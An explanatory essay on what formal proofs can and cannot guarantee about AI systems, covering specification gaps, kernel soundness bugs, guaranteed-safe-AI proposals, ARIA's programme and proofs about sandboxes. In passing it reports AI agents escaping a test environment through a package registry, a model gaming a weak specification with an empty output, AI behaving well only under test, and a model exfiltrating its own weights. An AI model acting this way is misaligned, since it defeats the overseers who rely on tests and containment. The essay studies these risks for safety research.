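# The limits of formal verification as assurance for AI systems

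## What a formal proof says and what it rests on

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system obeys a written rule. An engineer describes the system and states the rule in the same formal language, then looks for a proof that the system as described always satisfies the rule. These proofs can be millions of lines long, so engineers check them with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of its logic.

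For most of its history, formal verification stayed niche because a proof took far more human labour than the program it was about. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, expected AI to change that, and it has. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, the MIT computer scientists Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe a proof of about 1.6 million lines that covers a small operating system. They finished it in 102 days with extensive help from AI agents.

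Formal proofs have become easier to produce, which has revived the hope of proving an AI system safe before switching it on. Some researchers think this is achievable. Others think proof can secure only the ordinary software around an AI, and still others think no proof can address the worst risks. Much of the disagreement is about what a proof covers.

### The parts of a proof

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project is a good example because all its parts are visible. The operating system is xv6, a Unix-like system of 6,657 lines that students use for coursework. The theorem is that if a user types "echo hello world", the only reply the machine can print on the screen is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

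That statement about permitted output is the specification, the formal account of what the system must or must not do. The system model is the mathematical description of the system. Here it consists of the exact bytes of the compiled operating system and a description of a RISC-V processor (an open chip design) in steps smaller than a single instruction. The environment assumptions are what the proof takes for granted about the system's surroundings, such as that the disk writes each sector completely or not at all, even if the power fails during the write.

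The proof is the 1.6 million lines, and nobody has to read them because a small core of the proof assistant, the kernel, checks every step. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the rest of the proof assistant can have bugs, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof that faulty automation produces.

Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must be right for the proof to mean anything: the specification, the models, the assumptions, the checker and the hardware. The trusted base can never be eliminated. As *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) puts it, "no proof about a real-world artifact is ever fully complete". Any part of the base can be wrong even when the checker accepts the proof, and this is easiest to see in the specification.

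### A sorting routine that sorts nothing

Suppose someone wants a routine that sorts lists of numbers, and writes down this specification: the routine returns a list in ascending order. In symbols, for a routine *f*,

for every list *l*, IsSorted(*f*(*l*)).

A list is in ascending order if no item is smaller than the item before it. The empty list meets this definition because it has no items. A routine that ignores its input and always returns the empty list can therefore be proved to return a list in ascending order. The proof takes a line or two, and the kernel correctly accepts it because the theorem is true, but the routine is useless for sorting.

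What the specification lacks is a clause requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) has the full version:

for every list *l*, permutation(*f*(*l*), *l*) and IsSorted(*f*(*l*)).

The empty-list routine now fails on any list with something in it. (A lazier repair, requiring only that the output be as long as the input, would let through a routine that returns nothing but zeros.)

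The checker did not find this gap because the proof was valid, and neither the statement nor the proof mentioned that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. A person who knew what sorting is for had to notice the omission in the statement, or run the routine and see that the numbers had vanished.

This happens outside textbooks too. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One specification was meant to describe a routine that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required that a number *x* be in the result exactly when *x* is in the input *and* occurs once in the result. If the result is the empty list, both sides of this condition are false for every *x*, so the condition holds. A model returned the empty list, with a proof, and Lean accepted it. Any sorted selection of distinct numbers from the input would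 also have passed. The file contained a commented-out test, with a sample list and the right answer, which the empty list would have failed. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand, they judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations of their originals.

The xv6 theorem has the same gap, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out. It limits what the machine may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a computer that printed nothing would satisfy it. They dealt with this by running the system in an emulator, typing the command and seeing the output.

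Systems engineers distinguish verification from validation. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that came out of a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, defines verification as justifying or guaranteeing that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). Validation means ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). The empty-list routine passes verification but fails validation. Verification in this sense includes formal proof, its strictest form, as well as testing and other weaker evidence. The Consensus uses "assurance" for the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended, which requires both verification and validation.

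### The rest of the trusted base

An error in a system model can go unnoticed. While proving properties of xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in the operating system and one in the processor model, an off-the-shelf model published by RISC-V International. A proof built on the uncorrected model could have been flawless and still have described a slightly different processor from the intended one.

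Assumptions about the environment can fail in more mundane ways. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) notes that a chip with verified logic works in place only if somebody fabricates and installs it correctly, feeds it correct data and gives it the right power. A less mundane failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment through its package registry, a server for fetching software. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that the engineers had tested a model of the environment in which the registry only fetched packages, while the real registry could also send its own requests. They argue that a proof of safety for that model would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

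A formal proof also rests on the kernel, the program that checks it. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it even though it was invalid. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the error to a missing check in the kernel. De Moura, Lean's creator, and his colleagues pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. A bug like this is a failure of soundness, the property that a checker never accepts a false claim. Once a kernel accepts a single contradiction, every statement can be proved from it.

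The false disproof also got past a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker, because of a second, unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, counts this against independent checkers and adds that he knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each program and the current version of nanoda had already fixed its bug. De Moura's argument seems stronger on this point, but only for users who keep both programs up to date.

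Kernels have also improved quickly since then. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now includes four additional ones. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of them under heavy human supervision and proved it consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's own code. Users must still trust the compiler and supporting software that run it, which is a real risk. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean approving a bogus proof because of a bug in a text-handling function outside the kernel.

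A proof also depends on the logic the kernel implements. Kang and Kim show that for safety theorems this logic only has to be consistent. Suppose a theory proves that no input ever makes program *P* misbehave, but some input does. Then *P* misbehaves on that input after a finite number of steps. The theory can reproduce those steps, so it also proves that *P* misbehaves, which contradicts the first proof and makes the theory inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so consistency remains an assumption. But every proof in the theory shares this one assumption, which logicians have been studying for a century.

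The kernel and the logic are the parts of the trusted base best protected against error, because thousands of people use them and each repair benefits every user. Specifications, models and assumptions are less protected because they are new to each project.

### Every input

A proof can go wrong in many ways, but it is still useful because it covers every input, while a test covers only one. Ten thousand successful runs of a sorting routine show only that it sorted those ten thousand lists. A program *P* is safe if, for every input *x* and every number of steps *s*, running *P* on *x* for *s* steps produces no violation. Passing tests can establish this only if they cover every case, which can mean checking 2ⁿ states for a computer with *n* bits of memory.

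A proof can use an invariant to prove a claim about infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. An invariant is a property that holds at the start, survives every step, and rules out the bad outcome. For example, suppose a routine sorts a list by removing numbers from the input one at a time and inserting each into its place in an output list. The invariant is that the output list is in ascending order and, together with the numbers still waiting, is a rearrangement of the original input. This holds at the start, when the output is empty and every number is waiting, and inserting a number into its place preserves it. When no numbers are waiting, the output is therefore a sorted rearrangement of the input.

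### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Two theorems seem to rule out formal verification. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops (the halting problem). Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every non-trivial semantic property, meaning any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify the alignment of a general AI.

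Kang and Kim adapt the standard proof to safety. Given any program *M* and some program *Q* that does harm, they construct a new program that first runs *M* in a harmless simulation and then, if *M* halts, behaves like *Q*. The new program does harm exactly when *M* halts. A method that could sort every program into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

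But the argument only rules out a method that works for every program. It relies on a program built so that its safety depends on an unrelated puzzle, and it leaves open whether a particular program, such as the sorting routine above, has a proof. Similarly, mathematicians continue to prove theorems even though no method can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build alignment into the architecture. If developers start with a finite set of components proven to have a property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build an infinite family of systems that all have it. In the paper's simplest example, a "judge" function inspects each output of a model, and the system substitutes a harmless dummy output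 whenever the judge rejects one. This works for any model that always finishes its computation, but the guarantee depends entirely on the judge, which acts as the specification. Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main practical difficulty.

The two theorems do imply that some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given theory, and that no rule can determine when to stop searching for a proof. A developer who wants a proof should therefore design the program from the start so that it can be proved safe. Neither theorem establishes whether anyone can build a capable AI this way, which is an engineering question.

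### Three things to prove something about

People who talk about "verifying an AI" may have any of three targets in mind.

The narrowest subject for a proof is the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. Once training ends, the network is a fixed mathematical function, and one can try to prove facts about its inputs and outputs. A common example is local robustness, which means that small changes to one given image do not change the network's answer. Checking every input is possible in principle but infeasible in practice, since there are 2⁶²⁷² possible greyscale images of just 28 by 28 pixels at eight bits per pixel.

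Ordinary software is a different target for verification, whether it surrounds an AI or an AI wrote it. The xv6 theorem, for example, covers a sandbox in which a user may run any unverified program. The program can print anything until the next restart, and the operating system will stay intact. The proof assumes nothing about the program, so it doesn't guarantee that the program's output is true or harmless.

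The broadest target for verification is the whole system acting in the world. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) describes an AI agent as a changing arrangement of model, tools, data, authority, context and human oversight. Dykstra warns that understanding the code that calls a model is different from understanding how the model behaves in context.

One of Dykstra's examples, an AI-mediated update to an automated insulin pump, shows how much the targets of proof can differ. An engineer might prove that the network's recommended dose changes only slightly when the glucose reading changes slightly, or that the pump's software never delivers more than a fixed maximum. Neither theorem establishes that the pump will not harm the patient, which is what she wants to know. Proving that would require a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system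 acts, including her body, the sensor, and what she eats. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want researchers to build such models.

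## The case for proving AI systems safe

Researchers who hope to prove AI systems safe want the proof to cover a system's effects on the world as well as its computations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals its name. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, are among its 17 authors. Two others, Tegmark and Omohundro, had already gone further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where they argued that proof is the only way to be certain of controlling an AI more intelligent than people.

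### The trouble with testing

If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That estimate only holds while conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

Advanced AI makes the problem worse because it can change the conditions it works in, and it may recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts. Some people also try to break the system. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

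Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous systems to be responsible for showing that those systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants are. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports having a theory of why a system is safe, but it is weaker support for formal proof, because engineers didn't use formal proof to make bridges reliable.

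Tegmark and Omohundro consider an adversarial AI that is cleverer than its testers. It could hide its own flaws and find flaws in other systems that people had missed. Proof appeals to them because "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible."

### Propose and check

The scheme has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which checks that the AI, or one of its outputs, satisfies the specification in that world model.

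An insulin pump makes a simple (much too simple) example. Suppose the world model says that one unit of insulin lowers the patient's blood glucose by at most 50 mg/dL, and that the sensor is wrong by at most 15. The specification says that her glucose must not fall below 70. The sensor reads 180, and the AI proposes a dose of *d* units. The dose is safe if

180 − 15 − 50*d* ≥ 70,

so any dose up to 1.9 units passes. If the AI proposes 1.5 units, it can attach a proof that her glucose will be at least 90, and a small checking program accepts the dose. If it proposes 2 units, the worst case is 65. No valid proof exists, and the pump refuses.

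The checker needs no information about how the AI chose the dose. Even if the AI were badly trained or hostile, an accepted dose would still satisfy the specification in the world model. So people can use an AI they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker, the specification and the world model.

The world model is the obvious weak point. If the patient goes for a run, her glucose falls for a reason the model leaves out, and a dose the verifier accepted could hurt her. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than can happen. The "at most 50" in the example does this, because the proof covers every response up to 50, including ones the patient never has. They would treat human behaviour the same way. The model would give a set of things a person might do, rather than a prediction,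 and the verifier would have to cover all of them.

They also plan for the model being wrong. In their self-driving example, monitors check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over that follows fewer safety rules and makes weaker assumptions about the road.

Tegmark and Omohundro extend the scheme from single systems to all of society's infrastructure. They start from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. They add hardware that will not operate without such a proof. In their plan, a terrorist group using AI to design a virus would have to get past three barriers. The design software would not produce a virus without a proof that it was harmless, the data centre would not run uncertified software, and the DNA synthesiser would not make the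 sequence.

In this plan, AI would write the code and the proofs. People would keep control of the specifications, with AI helping them notice omissions. AI would not be allowed to write the proof checker, but Lean's developers have already relaxed that rule by including a kernel that Claude wrote.

The two papers differ over what to do with neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues leave the network in place and verify its outputs or the system around it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the most powerful verified systems will mostly not be neural networks. They argue that networks are special because training can improve them through many small adjustments, which nobody can do with ordinary programs. Once training has found a good algorithm, an AI could rewrite it as ordinary code that is easier to verify, or interpretability tools, which analyse a network's internal workings, could extract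 it.

This is the most speculative part of their plan. They concede that an AI able to write out all its own knowledge as code might already have to be as intelligent as a person, which some researchers would consider too late. They ask for a modest benchmark, which would test whether a tool can recover the sorting algorithm from a network trained to sort lists.

### Why checking is cheap

Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds. Proofs, too, are usually harder to find than to check. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so blind search soon becomes hopeless. A checker only has to check one string. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

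AI helps search for proofs, partly by guessing good intermediate steps. Suppose a proof is a string of 40 zeros and ones, which gives about a trillion candidates. If an AI can guess a statement halfway along, it can search for two proofs of 20 symbols each, with only about two million candidates in total. The AI can be unreliable, because a bad guess wastes time but cannot make a false theorem pass the proof check.

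They wrote in 2023 that AI could not yet verify code on the scale they needed but would probably be able to soon. The 1.6-million-line proof about xv6 suggests they were roughly right.

Proofs about neural networks need other methods, because it may be impossible to find the usual kind of proof for a network that controls a power grid. For such cases, Ammann favours "neural certificates" in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. The number is zero at the desired resting point and positive everywhere else, and it falls as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If such a function exists, the system settles towards the resting point. Engineers can train a second network to serve as this function, and the checker then only has to confirm that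 it has the required properties, which takes much less work than finding the function.

### Guarantees short of certainty

Dalrymple and colleagues accept much less than certain proof that an AI will never do harm, which is the idea critics often attack. They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each component has its own scale, so level 5 on one is unrelated to level 5 on another.

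| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
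| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
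| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failure seems likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, but the other two components can be at lower levels, and one system can mix levels. A car maker might model its sensors rigorously and pedestrians much more loosely. The specification can also be simpler than the task. For example, engineers can formally define not hitting anything, even though nobody can formally define recognising a pedestrian correctly.

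The most ambitious world models would be based on physics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect these models to require immense computation, and they say physics alone would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics, so researchers would have to infer them from data.

A proof can also take account of doubts about its own world model. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a verifier proves that the system stays safe in the model for *n* steps. The probability that it stays safe in reality is then at least

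(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a controller makes one decision per second, with a one-in-a-million chance of model error each time, the formula guarantees safety with a probability of about 99.6% over an hour, but only about 35% over twelve days. The true probability could be much higher, since most model errors do no harm. But this kind of guarantee weakens quickly over time unless the model is extremely accurate, and somebody has to justify the value of ε, probably with the sort of evidence that proof was meant to replace.

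### Is the world too complicated?

The best-known objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers. The first, as noted above, is that a model can include its own uncertainty. Second, they argue that an AI able to take control from humanity would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for those plans should be predictable enough for a safety model. Third, they say that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model just makes those beliefs explicit.

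The last answer is right, and it is a good reason to write world models even when no proof follows. The argument from dangerous plans is less convincing, because a safety model has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works and can choose a part of the world that is easy to predict. The AI's own knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models of people.

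Tegmark and Omohundro answer sceptics by arguing that there is no alternative to proving AI systems safe. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, if no proof exists that it is safe, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find and use that sequence. They conclude that people need technology that can be proven safe, and that it would be worth spending a large sum, possibly trillions of dollars, to get it.

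The logic is sound for a computer considered on its own, but it concerns whether a proof exists, and developers only know whether they have found one. A safe system might have no proof short enough for anyone to write down, so the lack of a known proof leaves people uncertain but doesn't show that the system has a flaw to exploit. Tegmark and Omohundro would reply that uncertainty is bad enough, because a clever adversary can fake other evidence that a system is safe but not a valid proof. That seems true, and it makes proof the best evidence wherever people can get it, but it doesn't show that they can get it for everything that matters.

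Omohundro has since defended a narrower version of the plan in a reply to Andrew Dickson, who doubts that anyone can model biology or society formally. Like Melo and colleagues, Omohundro responds to the halting problem by proposing that engineers design systems to be provable, and he wants them to do the same with physical systems. He adds that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has formal models built on those laws.

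Another reader asked whether Omohundro was claiming that one could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. He answered that he focuses on infrastructure that can withstand attacks by AI: software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and institutions that are hard to manipulate. Protected hardware would let people limit how much computing power an AI can use and whether it can copy itself.

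This version is much easier to defend, since a lock is easier to specify than good behaviour. It is also less ambitious. Omohundro grants that a hostile AI might hide and gather resources outside the protected infrastructure, and that this could be a huge problem. The outcome he hopes for requires every AI to run on one proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before then the most dangerous.

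### What researchers have built

The biggest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. It began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027.

ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act in the real world only when its actions come with a mathematical guarantee. It hoped working examples would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way. In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine British teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

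The programme then changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a plan to fund a dedicated team to train AI for the work, and moved the £18 million to software tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the skills the programme needed, so he would probably have rejected every applicant.

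ARIA then dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems such as power grids and supply chains. ARIA had wanted to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the assumption that companies might refrain from releasing high-risk AI openly. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get the same AI without one. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

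ARIA stopped pursuing the gatekeeper because AI advanced too fast and too openly, which is a problem for the political half of the plan. The gatekeeper didn't fail a technical test, and the technical half of the plan remains mostly untested.

ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. The teams will work in eight-week sprints, and in each sprint an independent group of attackers will try to break what they have built (Ammann, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, 2026). A further call, with a cut-off of 31 October 2026, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*). ARIA also funds theory, including work at the University of Birmingham on certificates for systems that involve chance (ARIA, *Funded projects*).

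The most impressive working demonstration predates the programme. Between 2012 and 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a project called HACMS that built formally verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break the software. The obstacle was the labour required. Ammann notes that seL4, a verified operating-system core of 9,300 lines that HACMS used, took about 27 person-years. AI has since made such work far less laborious, and in October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

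These results are about conventional software, where the specification is fairly clear and the world model can be small. There are far fewer results for AI acting in messier settings, and requiring a proof before every action an advanced AI takes in the world is still only a proposal. One ARIA team, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their work, and identified promising uses. According to ARIA, the team is still building and testing its tools with industrial partners.

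### What would have to be true

When proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty moves to the specifications and assumptions. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated there, so people will have to read them with care. The case for proving AI systems safe depends largely on how well they can do that. It is unclear whether anyone can translate a law, or a rule such as "do not harm the patient", into formal language without losing the part that matters. If an AI does the translating, it is also unclear how a person who doesn't read formal logic can tell whether the result means what she intended. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of harm, and a proof that uses one of them doesn't establish safety under the others, which leaves open the question of who should choose the definition.

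Other conditions concern the system itself. The model in the proof has to match the real machine, including its hardware and anything an attacker can do to it. Developers also have to redo the proof whenever they change the system, perhaps every week. They may be unable to afford this, or unwilling to wait for the result before releasing each new version. Even if one developer meets all these conditions, other people would still need protection from AIs whose owners never asked for a proof.

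## The case for proving the software around AI

A trained network is a file of numbers that does nothing until ordinary programs load it, run it, pass it text and carry out the commands it writes. Some researchers therefore try to prove things about the software around the network, and leave the network's behaviour to other methods, such as training, testing and monitoring. This software includes programs that contain a model or deliver its answers to users, as well as programs that models write.

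A proof about the software around an AI system has to establish much less than a proof for guaranteed safe AI. Nobody has to model a patient's body or define harm. The specification can be something like "this program never writes outside its own memory", which engineers already know how to state formally.

### Containers that work for any model

The xv6 theorem assumed nothing about the program in the sandbox, so it would still hold if that program were a hostile AI. The main attraction of this approach is that developers don't have to redo the proof for every new model, as they do with safety tests, as long as they don't change the sandbox.

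Suppose a company wants to protect its model's weights, which fill a terabyte, from theft, and its server's specification caps outgoing traffic at one gigabyte a day. If engineers prove that the software enforces the cap, copying the weights out through that connection would take at least a thousand days. The cap applies whether the thief is a person or the model itself, and it will still apply to next year's model. It doesn't restrict what the daily gigabyte contains, which could include bad medical advice or a working cyberattack.

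*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The participants ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among possible priorities. They meant provable mechanisms that stop specific dangerous actions by an AI, such as copying data out without permission. They ranked rules for what AI agents may access third, and research on getting AI to write more secure code fifth. Co-author Everett Smith also co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for AI agents, and the paper discloses that its advice on formal verification could expand that company's market. The ranking is evidence that experts want such proofs, but it can't show how well the proofs would work.

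Ordinary software needs better protection now because AI has become good at breaking it. Anthropic regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a five-step scale. The earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the third step only once in about 7,000 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets, so a sandbox with a similar flaw would not contain such a model for long.

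Engineers have also begun to use formal methods on the software that runs AI agents. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the company's kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes, which fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on which of two operations happens first). Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this good news but add that such a run doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that more work is needed, but they are right that fixing some bugs doesn't prove that none remain.

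### Why AI is suited to writing proofs

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann made an influential case for this approach in *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), just before the large AI-written proofs of 2026. He argues that for most software, bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs that would have removed them, since a project like seL4 needed 23 lines of proof for every line of code. Developers also had little reason to pay for proofs, because users suffer most of the damage from bugs. If AI makes proofs much cheaper, verification becomes worthwhile for far more software.

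Kleppmann also argues that language models can safely write proofs even though they sometimes produce confident nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. He calls it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, but the kernel bugs of July 2026 showed that it can happen.

De Moura makes the same case in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* He explains that users have to trust only Lean's kernel, and that they can also run a proof through other checkers.

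AI-written proofs also have an advantage over ordinary AI-written code. If an AI writes a sprawling, ugly program, somebody may have to understand it later. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the statement being proved is correct, the contents of the proof hardly matter as long as the proof exists. He makes exceptions for proofs that people have to adapt when the code changes and for proofs so complicated that they use up the checker's memory.

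Langley had seen earlier attempts at automation disappoint. The programming language F\*, for example, hands parts of a proof to a solver, a program that searches for proofs of logical formulas. The solver handles simple cases well, but on a slightly harder one it can run for hours with no sign of whether it will finish. Experienced users learn to phrase everything in ways the solver can handle. Language models are more flexible because they can try another approach when one gets stuck.

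AI agents can also work on a proof for a very long time. Mathematicians had expected a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. When Anthropic gave Claude the job, dozens of agents wrote one in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. They used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments a language model generates), or roughly 460 for each line of the finished proof. Humans gave them occasional high-level instructions.

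Fermat's theorem was unusually easy to specify because Lean's main mathematical library already contained the statement. A separate program confirmed that Claude had proved that exact statement. There is, however, no agreed one-line statement of what a web browser should do. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to specifications, but he thinks writing one is far easier than writing a proof by hand. He expects AI to help translate between ordinary and formal language, and considers the risk of losing some of the meaning manageable.

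He also hopes that people will stop reading AI-written code altogether, as they long ago stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce. There is already a small example involving FizzBuzz, a children's counting game in which multiples of three become "Fizz" and multiples of five become "Buzz". Programmers compete to print the sequence as fast as possible. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) had AI agents write a version in 1,053 lines of assembly language, a notation for individual machine instructions. It printed at least 334 gigabytes per second, against a human record of 224. One Lean theorem covers every byte it prints, so people don't need to check the heavily tuned assembly by eye. But most useful programs can't be completely specified in a single sentence, as FizzBuzz can.

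### How much software can people verify?

Before the biggest projects of 2026, there was a respectable argument that only small programs would ever be affordable. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* sets it out. Limited evidence suggested that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the specification, and that specifications grow in step with code. If a program of *L* lines took *P* person-years to verify, a program of *n* lines would then take about

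*P* × (*n* / *L*)².

seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years to verify. If effort grows with the square of program size, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. Even if AI made the work ten times faster, it would occupy 40 people for five years. The essay concludes that, without a major effort to improve the tools, funders should stay well below 500,000 lines, a small fraction of the roughly 40 million in Linux.

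The estimate of AI's help now looks too low. By the same formula, the 6,657 lines of xv6 should have taken almost nine person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 102 days, which is about sixteen times faster if both worked on nothing else. The comparison is rough because the two teams proved different kinds of theorem and the formula is based on a single project.

If effort does grow with the square of program size, verifying many small programs is a better use of effort than verifying one large one. Ten libraries of 10,000 lines each would take 200 person-years by the formula, a tenth of the figure for one program of 100,000 lines. Small libraries are also good targets because many larger programs depend on them.

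Even if proofs took no effort, developers might not use the verified software. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, yet most developers stayed with the unverified OpenSSL. Switching would have meant rewriting their applications, because miTLS offers a different set of functions. This is a good reason to verify the libraries people already use instead of writing better ones.

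### Turning tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, took this approach in October 2026. They chose libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used open-source software by fuzzing (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs it has generated and checks for crashes. The researchers included Zeldovich, who had worked on the xv6 proof.

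A fuzzer can't call a library directly, so for each test somebody writes a short program called a harness. The harness takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the library in a sensible way, so it already contains a human decision about how to use the library.

The researchers turned these tests into formal specifications automatically. For a compiled program *B*, made from a harness and its library, the theorem has roughly this form:

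for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, *B* run on *x* exits normally.

"Exits normally" means that the program finishes without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). An assertion is a check that stops the program if something the programmers rely on is false. There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ possible files below the size limit, so no amount of fuzzing could establish that the program exits normally on all of them.

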